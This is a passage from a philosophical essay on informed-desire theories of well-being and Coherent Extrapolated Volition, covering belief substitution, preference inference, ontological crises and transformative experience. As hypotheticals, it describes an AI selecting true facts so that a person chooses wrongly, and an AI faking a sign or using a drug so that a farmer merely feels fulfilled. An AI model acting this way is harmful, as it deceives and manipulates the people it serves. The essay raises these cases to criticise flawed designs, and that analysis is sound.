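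For an AI that only models people, Arbital's rule seems the most workable, provided the AI leaves out moral verdicts and its own conclusions about the person's volition. Consent still matters when the AI tells people things or acts on them, rather than only modeling them. A further problem is whether the AI should also leave out knowledge that would damage the informed self.

### Why the informed self can't be told what is good

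Suppose gardening is good for Fred because his informed self would want it for him. Suppose also that the informed self knows every fact, including what is good for Fred, and wants gardening for him because it knows gardening is good for him. Then gardening was already good for Fred before the informed self wanted it, so the informed self's desire doesn't explain why it is good. If gardening instead becomes good only once the informed self wants it, then there was no such fact for the informed self to learn.

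The circularity also allows too many answers. If we tell the informed self that opera is good for Fred, it will want opera for him, because it wants what is good for him, and so according to the theory opera is good for him. If we had said gardening instead, the theory would have confirmed gardening. An AI that added its own conclusion about Fred's volition to what the modelled Fred knows could confirm almost any conclusion in the same way, as long as the modelled Fred trusted it.

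Firth avoids circularity by making his ideal observer omniscient about non-ethical facts only. The observer also perceives and imagines everything vividly, has no personal stake and no particular passions, and is consistent and otherwise normal. An act is right if any such observer would approve of it. If the observer first had to know that the act was right, the approval couldn't explain why it was right. Sobel draws a similar line for a person's own good, giving the informed person an accurate view of the "nonnormative facts" about what each option would be like.

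The line between facts and moral judgments is sometimes hard to find. "Caged chimpanzees pace and pull out their own hair" looks like a plain fact, and "caging chimpanzees is wrong" looks like a verdict, but "caging chimpanzees is cruel" seems to be both. If an AI left out every word like "cruel", it might give a thin description of the cage, but if it kept them all, it would be adding moral opinions.

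Some philosophers accept that goodness comes before desire, which is the order the circle threatens to bring back. James Griffin, as Shemmer reports, holds that it is reasonable to want only what is desirable, valuable or good, so desire should follow goodness. On that view, it does no harm to tell the informed self what is good, but the informed self's wants are then at most evidence of what is good. Under a full-information theory, they must be more than evidence.

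Because CEV is a procedure for an AI and not necessarily a definition of goodness, adding moral facts to it avoids the contradiction, but it would still make the procedure pointless. An AI that already knew what was good could act on that directly, without working out what billions of people would want. If it didn't know, the "facts" it added would be its builders' opinions. In an Arbital example, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and give it their ideal of a glorious death in battle. If they had used CEV but listed that ideal among the facts, the result might have been much the same.

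Leaving moral facts out also makes agreement easier. In Arbital's comparison, two honest scientists disagree about the mass of an electron, and neither will let the other program his preferred figure into an AI. They could still agree to give the AI a good method of inference and accept what it finds. People who disagree about morality might agree on a procedure that gives everyone the same non-moral facts. However, the comparison assumes that moral questions, like the question of the electron's mass, have one answer for everyone, which Arbital describes as unlikely.

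Arbital goes further and treats "right", for a given person at a given time, as meaning whatever the extrapolation would output. Moral facts then exist, but they are outputs of the extrapolation and can't be inputs to it. If a trustworthy AI told you that after enough thought you wouldn't want to eat cows, you would have learned something true about whether eating them is right. You could use that when deciding what to eat, but the version of you inside the calculation couldn't, because the calculation isn't finished.

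One might object that this would shut out a real moral truth. Yudkowsky replies that if there is a "chain of moral logic" that every open-minded human hearer must follow, the extrapolation would produce it anyway, in the round after the first version of the procedure had run. He doesn't expect this, but says he planned for it. The reply works for arguments, because a person can follow an argument from premises they already accept, without being told the conclusion in advance. It doesn't cover a moral truth that leaves some open-minded people unmoved. Arbital holds that no moral argument could move every possible mind, since an AI that cares only about paperclips would go on making them without any error in its reasoning. Yudkowsky needs only humans to agree, which is more plausible, but they could still agree on something false. Anyone who thinks moral truth is independent of what humans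 would come to want will therefore find the reply incomplete.

### When one more fact makes things worse

Loeb's examples suggest that better information leads to better wants. That is not true of every single fact. Suppose the diamond is in box B and Fred, this time, leans towards box B, giving it a 60% chance. Left alone, he takes box B and gets the diamond. Now add a true fact: a jeweller came this morning to see to box A. Fred thinks that a jeweller would come 60% of the time if box A held a diamond, and 10% of the time if it was empty. He multiplies each figure by the chance he had given to that possibility:

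- Diamond in A, and a jeweller comes: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- Diamond in B, and a jeweller comes: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The chance that the diamond is in box A is now 0.24 out of 0.30, or 80%. Fred reasons correctly, takes box A, and finds it empty. He would not have chosen that box if he had also known that the jeweller had come to mend the hinge on an empty box.

Fred has been unlucky, and on average the news about the jeweller helps. In 100 cases with these probabilities, things would go like this:

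| Diamond is in | Jeweller came to box A? | Cases | Fred hears nothing | Fred hears whether the jeweller came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 24 | Takes B, loses | Takes A, wins |
| A | No | 16 | Takes B, loses | Takes B, loses |
| B | Yes | 6 | Takes B, wins | Takes A, loses |
| B | No | 54 | Takes B, wins | Takes B, wins |

Without the news Fred wins 60 times, and with it he wins 78 times. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967: someone who updates their probabilities correctly and picks the best option given those probabilities can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence first. They can still do worse in a particular case, and Fred's is one of the six where this happens.

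The average also depends on how the facts reach him. Suppose a helper wants Fred to lose and mentions the jeweller only in those six cases. If Fred trusts the helper and infers nothing from what the helper leaves out, he now wins only 54 times in 100, although everything he has heard is true. A well-meaning AI could do similar damage with a bad rule for selecting facts. Suppose it considers facts one at a time and tells the Fred who leans towards box B only those that would change his choice. The jeweller's visit would change his choice, so the AI adds it, even though it is misleading on its own. The news that the jeweller only mended the hinge on an empty box A would correct the false impression, but by itself it would leave him choosing box B, so the AI leaves it out.

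The campaigner who learns about the bitterness but not about the dye is in much the same position as Fred. "Knew more" therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement at each step. For a question like Fred's, improvement is guaranteed only when there are enough facts to settle the matter, and an AI working with incomplete knowledge can't always tell whether it has them. Yudkowsky proposes, as one safeguard, that a young AI shouldn't guess when the result becomes too unpredictable, but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer. That wouldn't help here, because an AI that knew only about the jeweller's visit would have gone from 60% confidence in the right box to 80% confidence in the wrong one, and the result would have looked more predictable.

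## Replacing a person's false beliefs while keeping their values

Once an AI has settled which facts to supply, it has to put them into its model of a person without altering what that person cares about. In a comment under the post by crazy88 and a co-author, Yudkowsky proposed belief substitution, which means separating the model's beliefs from its final values, replacing those beliefs with the AI's, and running the model again. He compared the problem to writing a chess program. Telling the programmer that the computer should make "good moves" doesn't help, because the computer can't check whether a move is good. It can check whether a position is won, and then search for moves that lead to won positions. A complete search would take far too long, but it gives the programmer something definite to approximate. Yudkowsky wanted an equally definite account of "what this person would want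 if they knew more". He thought that accurately modeling someone's decisions was, like perfect chess, straightforward in principle. Separating the model's beliefs from its values is much harder.

### The bleach example in numbers

Decision theory has a standard formula that keeps belief and value apart, at least for someone whose preferences are consistent. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its worth:

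EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

P contains the person's beliefs and U contains their values. Belief substitution changes P and leaves U alone.

In the example of the glass of bleach mistaken for water, suppose there is also a tap in the next room. Water from the glass is worth 10 to the drinker, water from the tap is worth 8 because of the walk, and swallowing bleach is worth −1,000. The drinker puts the chance that the glass holds bleach at 0.1%. The AI, which saw someone fill the glass, puts it at 98%.

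| Whose probabilities | Drink from the glass | Walk to the tap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drinker's | 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 8.99 | 8 | Glass |
| The AI's | 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × (−1,000) = −979.8 | 8 | Tap |

With these values, the choice switches to the tap once the chance of bleach passes about 0.2%, so the AI doesn't need to be anywhere near 98% sure of bleach. Even if it thought the glass was 99% likely to hold water, it would conclude that the person would want to walk to the tap, since drinking from the glass would have an expected value of −0.1. It could therefore overrule the drinker even though both of them think the glass almost certainly holds water.

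That seems right, but it depends on rating the bleach at −1,000. A second drinker might expect to spit the bleach out and rate it at only −100. For them, a glass with a 1% chance of bleach is worth 8.9, still better than the tap. The AI therefore has to know how strongly a person feels about each outcome, as well as which outcomes they prefer.

### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose the second drinker already thinks there is a 1% chance that the glass contains bleach, but minds bleach less than the first drinker, who dreads it and is nearly certain the glass is safe. Both reach for the glass. If the AI also puts the chance at 1%, the first drinker should get tap water and the second should be left alone, but an AI that has only seen them reach for the glass can't tell them apart. A third person might know that the glass contains bleach and intend to be poisoned. Belief substitution would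 leave that choice unchanged because there is no false belief to correct.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s and computer scientists, working separately, since around 2000. Computer scientists call their version inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys both fields and explains why behaviour alone can't show what a person believes and values. Suppose a person faces 10 kinds of situation and can act in three ways in each. Twenty numbers describe the person's behaviour, two for each situation, because the probabilities of the three acts must add up to one. By Rawat and Rust's count, it takes 321 numbers to describe the beliefs, values and discount for delay that might explain that behaviour.

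Researchers usually close this gap by assuming that they already know either the beliefs or the values. Economists studying professional tennis, for example, could reasonably assume that servers want to win the game, so they inferred from the direction of the serves what the servers believed about their chances. They concluded that some of those beliefs were distorted. More often, researchers assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their values. That doesn't work for belief substitution, which is meant for cases where the beliefs are false. An AI that assumed the drinker knew the glass contained bleach would conclude that the drinker likes bleach.

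Knowing a person's beliefs isn't always enough to work out their values either. Suppose Fred thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond is in box A and a 10% chance that it is in box B. On the obvious account of his values, having the diamond is worth 10 and choosing a box is worth nothing in itself, so box A is worth 9 to him and box B is worth 1. On a perverse account, Fred doesn't care about the diamond, but choosing box A is in itself worth 9 to him and choosing box B is worth 1. Both accounts predict that he takes box A. But if the AI replaces his beliefs with its own knowledge that the diamond is in box B, he wants box B on the obvious account and still wants box A on the perverse one.

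This is a simple case of a general result that Rawat and Rust report. You can move worth between an act and the situations it is expected to lead to without changing any of the person's choices, as long as their beliefs stay the same. Belief substitution changes those beliefs, so the rival accounts can then predict different choices. A second observation could rule out the perverse account of Fred, which fails if he takes box B on a day when he thinks the diamond is there. Similarly, mathematicians have proved that if an agent acts in two environments that differ enough, its choices determine its values up to a constant, provided it pursues those values sensibly.

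### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about people's values without assuming that people pursue them sensibly. They divide a person into values and a "planner" that turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. They assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

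Their first theorem is that any values whatever are compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: for any values you like, there is a planner that ignores them and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Imagine that the drinker swallows some of the bleach, screams and calls an ambulance. Here are three explanations that fit everything the drinker does:

- The drinker has no values, and acts by a fixed rule.
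- The drinker is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they did, including the screaming.
- The drinker hates everything they did and is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option available.

These explanations are absurd, and the usual way to rule them out is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for the person's behaviour, each absurd explanation takes only a few more lines, while a sensible one has to include a lot of detail about how people go wrong. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include the size of that difference.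 Reversing both the values and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so we can't even tell from simplicity whether the drinker wants to be poisoned or to avoid it.

Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. The first theorem is certain but nearly trivial. The claim that the absurd explanations are among the simplest holds for any reasonable programming language, but nobody has precisely defined "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation must be complicated, but they label this a conjecture.

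Yudkowsky's AI would also look inside people's heads, as well as watch what they do. This would help a lot, because a brain scan could show that the drinker was expecting water, but someone still has to decide which patterns in a brain count as expecting and which count as wanting. Speech also has to be interpreted. When the drinker gasps "I thought it was water", the observer learns something only by assuming that people usually tell the truth about such things. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They think human beings must share many of them, since we often agree about what other people want and where they have gone wrong. Their result therefore leaves belief substitution possible, but whoever builds the AI has to supply assumptions that observation can't provide, and those assumptions partly determine which values the AI finds.

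Two years earlier, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had built a program that makes such assumptions explicit. Its input is the route a simulated person takes around a small grid with two donut stores, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Each possible explanation of the route specifies the person's beliefs, how much they like each place, how strongly they prefer pleasures that come soon, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how random their choices are. The program starts by treating these explanations as equally likely, then uses Bayes's rule to give more weight to those that make the observed route more likely.

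In one case, the person walks to the vegetarian cafe by a long route instead of a short one that passes a donut store. The noodle shop is closed. The person may have avoided the short route because they knew they would give in to the donuts, or they may have wanted noodles, not known the shop was closed, and settled for the cafe. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk in their own words, and the three kinds of explanation that scored highest with them also scored highest in the program.

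A helper needs to know which explanation is correct. If the person wanted noodles, correcting their false belief about the noodle shop lets them take the short route to the cafe. But if they were avoiding temptation, the short route takes them past the donuts, and a helper who assumed the detour was a mistake would spoil their plan.

There is little evidence that the program infers people's values correctly. In another test, a simulated person chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person really prefers the cafe, and 54% of 50 volunteers also thought so. The margin of error was seven points, so the true share could be less than half. Agreement with volunteers is also a weak standard, since people may share wrong assumptions. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

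Researchers have since designed these programs to account for more kinds of human error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists methods that learn how people fall short of their best choices, and others that gain information from watching people who are uncertain, but it still describes the basic problem as underspecified. Rawat and Rust cite a practical success, a system that inferred drivers' and other travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But most people who ask for directions want to reach a destination, so their basic goal is not in dispute. Rawat and Rust conclude that valid predictions about changed circumstances need strong assumptions that are hard to check. They also found relatively little work on people who reason imperfectly, or on how to tell whether a poor choice comes from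 a false belief or from poor planning.

Even when an agent's goal is known, its behaviour may not reveal its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), which studies AI systems rather than people, describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Two different models of how the body works both predict that, in ordinary patients, the first treatment succeeds 60% of the time and the second 40%. For patients whose blood pressure is held up by another drug, one model predicts success rates of 80% for the first treatment and 20% for the second, while the other predicts 40% and 80%. Watching the AI treat ordinary patients can't show which model it relies on. Similar ambiguity about a person's beliefs would matter little for belief substitution if the person's values were already known, because the AI doing the substitution will discard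 those beliefs anyway. But it usually needs to know the beliefs first to work out the values.

### Wanting things that do not exist

Even a perfect separation of beliefs from values leaves a problem, because some values are about things that exist only in a person's beliefs. A farmer fasts for a week every spring to please the god of the harvest. He would want to please the god even if the harvest didn't depend on it, so this is a final desire. Suppose pleasing the god is worth 20 to him and the discomfort of fasting is worth −3. He is 95% sure that the fast pleases the god, so he values it at 0.95 × 20 − 3 = 16. If the god turns out not to exist, the AI's probability that the fast pleases the god is 0. With that probability, the fast is worth 0 × 20 − 3 = −3, and the model of the farmer stops fasting.

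The farmer's values haven't changed, since pleasing the god still counts for 20. But no act can please the god, so in practice the procedure drops the desire. Sometimes this is clearly right, as in Rawls's example of someone who wants to prove that π is algebraic. It would also be right if the farmer had fasted only to get rain, because the AI could help him dig a well. It is less clearly right if the fast was at the centre of his life, because the formula makes his spring easier but doesn't replace what he lost.

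De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes a worse version of the problem. An ontology here is a model of the world, including the things and states in it. He imagines an artificial agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The old goal assigns no value to any state of the new model. The formula still gave an answer for the farmer, but it can't give one for this agent, because P and U refer to different sets of outcomes and so can't be multiplied.

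De Blanc's remedy is to match each state in the new model with one or more states in the old, then give the new state the value its match had. He tried this with an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searched for the matching that made the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible, both about the effect of a move and about what the agent would see. In the best of ten runs, it matched the ends with the ends and split the new corridor's middle position about equally between the old corridor's two inner positions. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

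The method works well here because the two corridors are nearly the same. De Blanc called it ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. People also make many such translations easily. They still wanted warm houses after learning quantum physics, because the new theory explains what warmth is. But it doesn't explain what the god of the harvest is. In the farmer's old picture of the world, good harvests tend to follow when the god is pleased, so a method that matched states by what they predict might match the god's pleasure with plenty of rain. The farmer would then value rain for its own sake as well as for his crops, and he would hardly agree that he had wanted this all along.

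A different translation would replace "pleases the god" with "would have pleased the god, if he existed". The farmer could go on fasting, much as someone might keep a promise to a dead friend. This translation preserves more of what he cared about, and some people who lose their faith do continue its observances. Others would think it a waste to go hungry for a week for a god who doesn't exist.

One could also avoid translation by basing the goal on the agent's own experiences, since these stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this for artificial agents because their designers care about the world, and experiences are only a stand-in for it. It would be just as bad for the farmer, because he wanted to please the god, and an AI could use a drug or a faked sign in the sky to make him merely feel that he had.

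The remaining option is to keep what the desire was for. Yudkowsky's Fred stops believing in celestial beings but still wants to be free of hatred, which is what attracted him to becoming one. Similarly, the farmer may have wanted to express gratitude for his food, and he could thank the neighbours who dug the irrigation ditches. This option is attractive when the person had such a reason. But if pleasing the god was a final desire, it wasn't for anything else, and the AI can only look for what caused the desire. It might find that the farmer learned to fast from his father and always wanted his father's approval. That could explain the desire without being what the farmer valued in it. An AI that put the father's approval in the god's place would have changed the farmer's values, when it was supposed to change only his beliefs.

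The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" in Yudkowsky's definition suggests leaving the choice to the farmer. But while he still believes, he will answer that the god is real and there is nothing to choose. Once he no longer believes, he has to answer from whatever values he has left, and those depend partly on what the AI did with the old desire. The AI could start from the desires that never involved the god, such as his love for his children, and use those to decide what happens to the rest. That might work well for someone who fasted once a year and otherwise thought little about religion, but someone who loved his children as gifts from the god may have very few such desires.

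## Knowing what a life would be like without having lived it

Belief substitution works on facts an AI can state, such as what is in the glass or whether the god of the harvest exists. A person choosing between whole ways of living also needs to know what each would be like. Philosophers call this knowledge by acquaintance when it comes from having had the experience, or from something equivalent, such as an accurate implanted memory. An AI could correct every probability in the expected-utility formula and still leave the person unable to judge the utilities. Someone who has never tasted pineapple, for example, may have no idea how much they would value eating it.

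### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill treated their judgment as final because he thought people have no other way to tell which of two pains is sharper, or whether a pleasure is worth enduring a particular pain for. He expected the judges to choose a life that uses the higher faculties even if it brings more discontent. He wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only one side of the question, while Socrates knows both.

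Socrates may not know both lives. He has eaten, drunk and dozed in the sun, but he did these things as Socrates. The fool's contentment comes partly from not missing philosophy, and Socrates can't have felt much of that after taking up philosophy. Mill wants judges who are equally able to enjoy both kinds of pleasure, but he admits that people often lose this ability. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which soon dies in most young people if their work and company give it no exercise. He uses this to explain why some youthful enthusiasts become lazy and selfish as they age. They can no longer enjoy the higher pleasures, so their choice isn't evidence against those pleasures. He adds that many people have broken down trying to combine the two kinds. So by Mill's own account, living one way can leave a person unable to judge another way of life.

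A full-information theory needs a single person who can compare every life open to them, whereas Mill could rely on many judges, who only had to compare kinds of pleasure.

### Sobel's argument that no single self could compare all the lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the full-information approach unworkable. His argument rests on two claims, which crazy88 and a co-author set out in their post:

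1. A person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them.
2. Experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another in an unbiased way.

The informed self has to compare all the lives open to the person, so it must have experienced the ones that can't be judged without living them. But experiencing some of them may make it unfit to experience the rest, so it seems that no single self could have all the experience the theory requires.

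The claim that some lives can be judged only from inside is true only if descriptions of those lives leave something out. The best-known illustration is Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Philosophers still argue about whether she learns a new fact or only gains an ability, such as being able to imagine red. Sobel's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because either way Mary would lack something that matters if she had to choose, before seeing any colour, between a career as a painter and one as a printer of black-and-white engravings.

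Sobel illustrates the claim about bias with a first kiss. Someone who has already kissed many people can't experience another kiss as they would a first one. The same goes for any life that depends on not having had certain experiences. Yudkowsky's Fred, who grew up among an isolated people, could return home after years of studying artificial intelligence, but he couldn't experience life there as someone who had never left.

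Some people would accept only a weak version of this claim, in which earlier experience slightly affects how a later life is experienced. Sobel needs the bias to be large enough to change how the lives compare. That is plausible for a religious vocation or a first love, but much less plausible for a choice between living in Leeds and Bristol.

### Reports, lives in series, and amnesia

Suppose a woman could become either a nun or a surgeon who never thinks about religion. How might her informed self come to know what each life would be like?

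The simplest method is to give her reports of the hours, income, friendships and regrets of people in each life. If nearly every nun like her describes morning prayer as the best part of the day, she has good evidence that she would value it too. But she still doesn't know what the experience is like. If she ranks the convent highly because the nuns do, her informed self is only adopting their judgment.

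Alternatively, she could live the lives in series and remember each one. If only one of the lives spoils the other, she can live that one second. Someone could grow up in a remote village before moving to the city, and so experience the village without comparing it to the city. But the surgeon who remembers thirty years in a convent is a lapsed nun, and any indifference she feels toward religion is different from that of a surgeon who was never a nun. If she lives the lives in the reverse order, she becomes a nun who remembers not believing. Neither order includes both of the lives that were originally open to her. With a thousand possible lives, she would live the last one remembering 999 others, and hardly anyone has that life as an option.

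Sobel thinks amnesia is the most plausible method. The woman lives as a nun, forgets it completely, lives as a surgeon, forgets that, and so on until she has lived every life. Then all her memories return, and she compares the lives. While she lives each life, her experience is unaffected by the others, so she could have a first kiss in several of them. The method therefore respects both of Sobel's claims.

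### What happens when the memories return

The amnesia kept her experiences of each life separate while she had them, but to compare them she has to remember them together. As a nun, she found the silence at dawn full of God's presence. When her memories return, she recalls the silence and how it felt, but she also recalls decades in which she had no use for God. She might now remember the mornings as peaceful but deluded, or her years as a surgeon as busy but empty. Either way, she judges from an outlook she had in neither life. Sobel objects that suddenly recollecting a life can be so unlike living it that the informed self may be unable to evaluate it properly.

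Something like this happens in ordinary life. An adult may vividly remember sobbing over a lost toy at the age of five but be unable to say how bad the loss was compared with losing a job, because they now judge it by adult standards.

The woman might avoid relying on recollection by scoring each life out of ten at its end, before she forgets it. Suppose she gives the convent nine and surgery seven. These scores show that the convent was better only if a point meant the same to her as a nun as it did as a surgeon, and she may have scored the convent highly because she had learned there to ask for little. crazy88 and the co-author observe that comparing one person's scores from different times raises the same difficulty as comparing scores from different people. Economists and philosophers have never agreed on how to compare scores between people.

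Sobel also argues that the process might drive the informed self mad. A thousand lives of 80 years would give her 80,000 years of memories at once, including contradictory loyalties and the deaths of children. A defender could stipulate that the informed self stays sane. Sobel replies that perhaps anyone similar enough to the original woman to set the standard for her good would go mad, so a self that stayed sane would be too unlike her to set it. This objection is weaker than the one about recollection, because it rests on a guess about how human minds would cope with something no human has experienced, and because the defender could restore the memories gradually, over as many years as necessary. More time wouldn't solve the recollection problem, because the person remembering the nun's life would still not be a nun.

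crazy88 and the co-author think that anyone who accepts Sobel's two claims has strong reason to build the amnesia method into CEV, which would then face the same objections. They suggest replacing the one self with a parliament of versions of the person who have lived different lives, but they concede that none of its members could compare their own life with all the others.

CEV also faces a difficulty of its own. Arbital's version gives people everything the AI knows, but an AI could know all the chemistry of pineapple without knowing how it tastes. To supply this knowledge by acquaintance, the AI would have to give its model of the person the experience itself or something equivalent. That makes Yudkowsky's worry about conscious simulations more serious, because if judging a life requires living through it, some simulated person has to live through the terrible ones.

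### How much acquaintance a comparison needs

People often compare lives they haven't lived. Someone who has never been in a labour camp can know that forty years there would be worse than a career in teaching. Sobel can agree, since he claims only that some lives can't be judged without having lived them. The dispute is over how much those cases matter.

A pair of lives that a theory can't rank counts against it only if the theory has to rank every pair. A definition can be good without settling every case, just as "bald" is a useful word although it doesn't classify every head. Suppose several informed selves, all equally well placed, reach different verdicts about the convent and the surgery. A defender of the theory could say that neither life is better for the woman, which may well be true. But such gaps would probably turn up in the choices that people find hardest, where they would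 most like an answer.

Another response is to require less information. Norlin, reviewing Rosati's article, pointed out that her arguments concern only theories that require a person to know everything about their options. They wouldn't apply to a theory that required only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Lewis's requirement of accurate imagination is also weaker than full information. If the woman can imagine convent life accurately enough, she needn't have been a nun. So living a life may not be the only way to become acquainted with it, but this leaves open whether anyone can imagine one that accurately. If we rely on the imagination she actually has, we may end up judging convent life by how it seems to her as an unbelieving medical student.

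A different reply is to work from the causes of desires. People come to like butter pecan ice cream because of how their taste receptors and earlier habits respond to it, so someone who understood these causes could predict that a person would like it before they tried it. Similarly, an AI might learn that intimacy, autonomy and absorbing work explain most of what this woman comes to prefer as she gets better informed. It could then look for lives with plenty of those things without anyone having to live them, which would also avoid the suffering simulations.

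The reply works if there is something definite to predict. If one fully informed version of the woman would prefer the convent, we could predict that from a good enough theory of her psychology, without producing that version. Rosati doubts that there is such a version. On Norlin's account of her argument, choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves your tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that it would have no personality of its own from which to prefer either. There would then be nothing to predict, however accurate the theory of causes. Norlin answers that Rosati hasn't shown that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one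 leads to vexing problems. That seems right, so the argument from causes isn't refuted. It answers the practical objection that no one could live a thousand lives, but it leaves open whether the comparison makes sense.

### Sobel's ice-cream test

Fifteen years after calling the approach unworkable, Sobel defended it against the charge that informed desires have no special claim to authority. He gave the example of a careful test to find someone's favourite flavour of ice cream. The testers would clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure the taster was about equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case lingering toothpaste affected the taste of the first flavour. They could run the test double-blind so that nobody could steer the result. These precautions are meant to show the taster accurately what eating each flavour is like, and they don't presuppose that the taster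 ought to like a particular one. Whichever flavour the taster then likes best is their favourite.

Sobel thinks that giving the informed self knowledge and experience has the same purpose. If you want something because you have the wrong idea of what it is like, your desire is in a sense for the thing you imagine rather than the real thing. He borrows Sidgwick's phrase "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", and holds that an idealization that can't guarantee such a forecast loses this justification.

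The comparison with ice cream makes his 1994 problem easy to see. A sip of water cleans the palate, but the amnesia method is meant to clear away a lifetime. The taster's tastes also stay the same throughout the test, while those of the woman who has been both nun and surgeon change. Sobel acknowledges this in a footnote, where he recalls that he, Velleman, Rosati and Loeb had all criticised full-information theories because they couldn't see how to supply a perfect forecast of every option, and he cites the first kisses again. He now describes informed-desire theories as the most plausible accounts of well-being available, but says that removing all the legitimate concerns about them is beyond his article. If the perfect forecast is what justifies listening to the informed self, then whether anyone could have one matters even more than it did in 1994.

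In practice, people manage with rough forecasts. Sobel mentions that visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, especially locals who probably share their tastes. It would be odd to refuse to ask just because hearing a recommendation isn't the same as tasting the food.

### Transformative experience

L. A. Paul reached a similar obstacle in decision theory by asking how an actual person could choose rationally. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have a one-time chance to become a vampire. Modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and you would gain immortality, strength and speed. All your friends and family have already done it and say it is amazing. To choose in the usual way, you would imagine life as a vampire and life as a human, give each a value, and pick the better. But you can't know what being a vampire is like until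 you are one. A review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this the "argument from radical ignorance".

Paul's serious example is having a first child. The argument is usually put something like this:

1. You can know what it is like to have a child of your own only if you have had one.
2. If you don't know what it is like, you can't give it a value by imagining it.
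3. A rational choice based on what each outcome would be like needs a value for each outcome.
4. So a childless person can't rationally choose on that basis.

*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* also begins its reconstruction with the first premise, which it calls the "Knowledge Premise". In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul holds that people who stay childless because of what they think parenthood would be like are no more rational than people who have children for that reason. However, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Rushton quotes Paul's caveat that the decision can still be rational, but not if you make it by imagining what having your child would be like and assigning a value to that.

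Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that the value of an experience you haven't had can be estimated. Suppose you have never tasted durian, and the alternative is a mango, which you know you would rate at 5. Of 100 people who otherwise share your tastes, 70 rated durian at 9 and 30 rated it at −2. If you have no reason to think you are unlike them, durian has an expected value of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5.7, so you should try it. You can calculate this without knowing what durian tastes like, though you may turn out to be among the 30. This seems to answer Paul's argument wherever enough similar people have already had the experience.

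It doesn't answer all of Paul's case. Villiger (2024), reviewing the replies to Paul, separates experiences that teach you something you couldn't otherwise know from those that change you personally, and some experiences do both. Tasting durian doesn't change your other preferences, but becoming a parent may, and most people at some point consciously decide whether to become parents, as Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) observe in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*. Suppose you now care most about uninterrupted work, and a survey shows that parents who used to be like you rate their lives at 9. They gave that score after they had come to care less about uninterrupted work. By your present standards the same life might deserve a 4, and you can't learn from a survey which standards to use.

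An AI that could model firsthand experience would be better placed to judge than the person choosing, because it could give a model of that person a vampire's experiences and ask for a verdict. The model would probably agree with the friends and family who have already become vampires. A model that kept the person's human tastes and had only an accurate description of vampire life might be revolted by drinking blood. The vampire version knows more, but the change that gave it this knowledge also removed the revulsion, so its enthusiasm doesn't show that the revulsion was a mistake.

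## Information that corrupts or unsettles a person's values

When the thirsty man in Loeb's example learns that his glass holds poison, he can see that his wish to drink rested on a mistake. Other true information changes what people want without exposing any mistake, even when they don't go through a transformation as drastic as becoming a vampire. The information can overwhelm people, deaden their feelings, reveal where one of their values came from, or persuade them because of how it is presented. An AI that gave its model of a person every fact would cause all these kinds of change, and its builders would need to decide which of the resulting desires it should act on.

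### Facts that overwhelm or deaden

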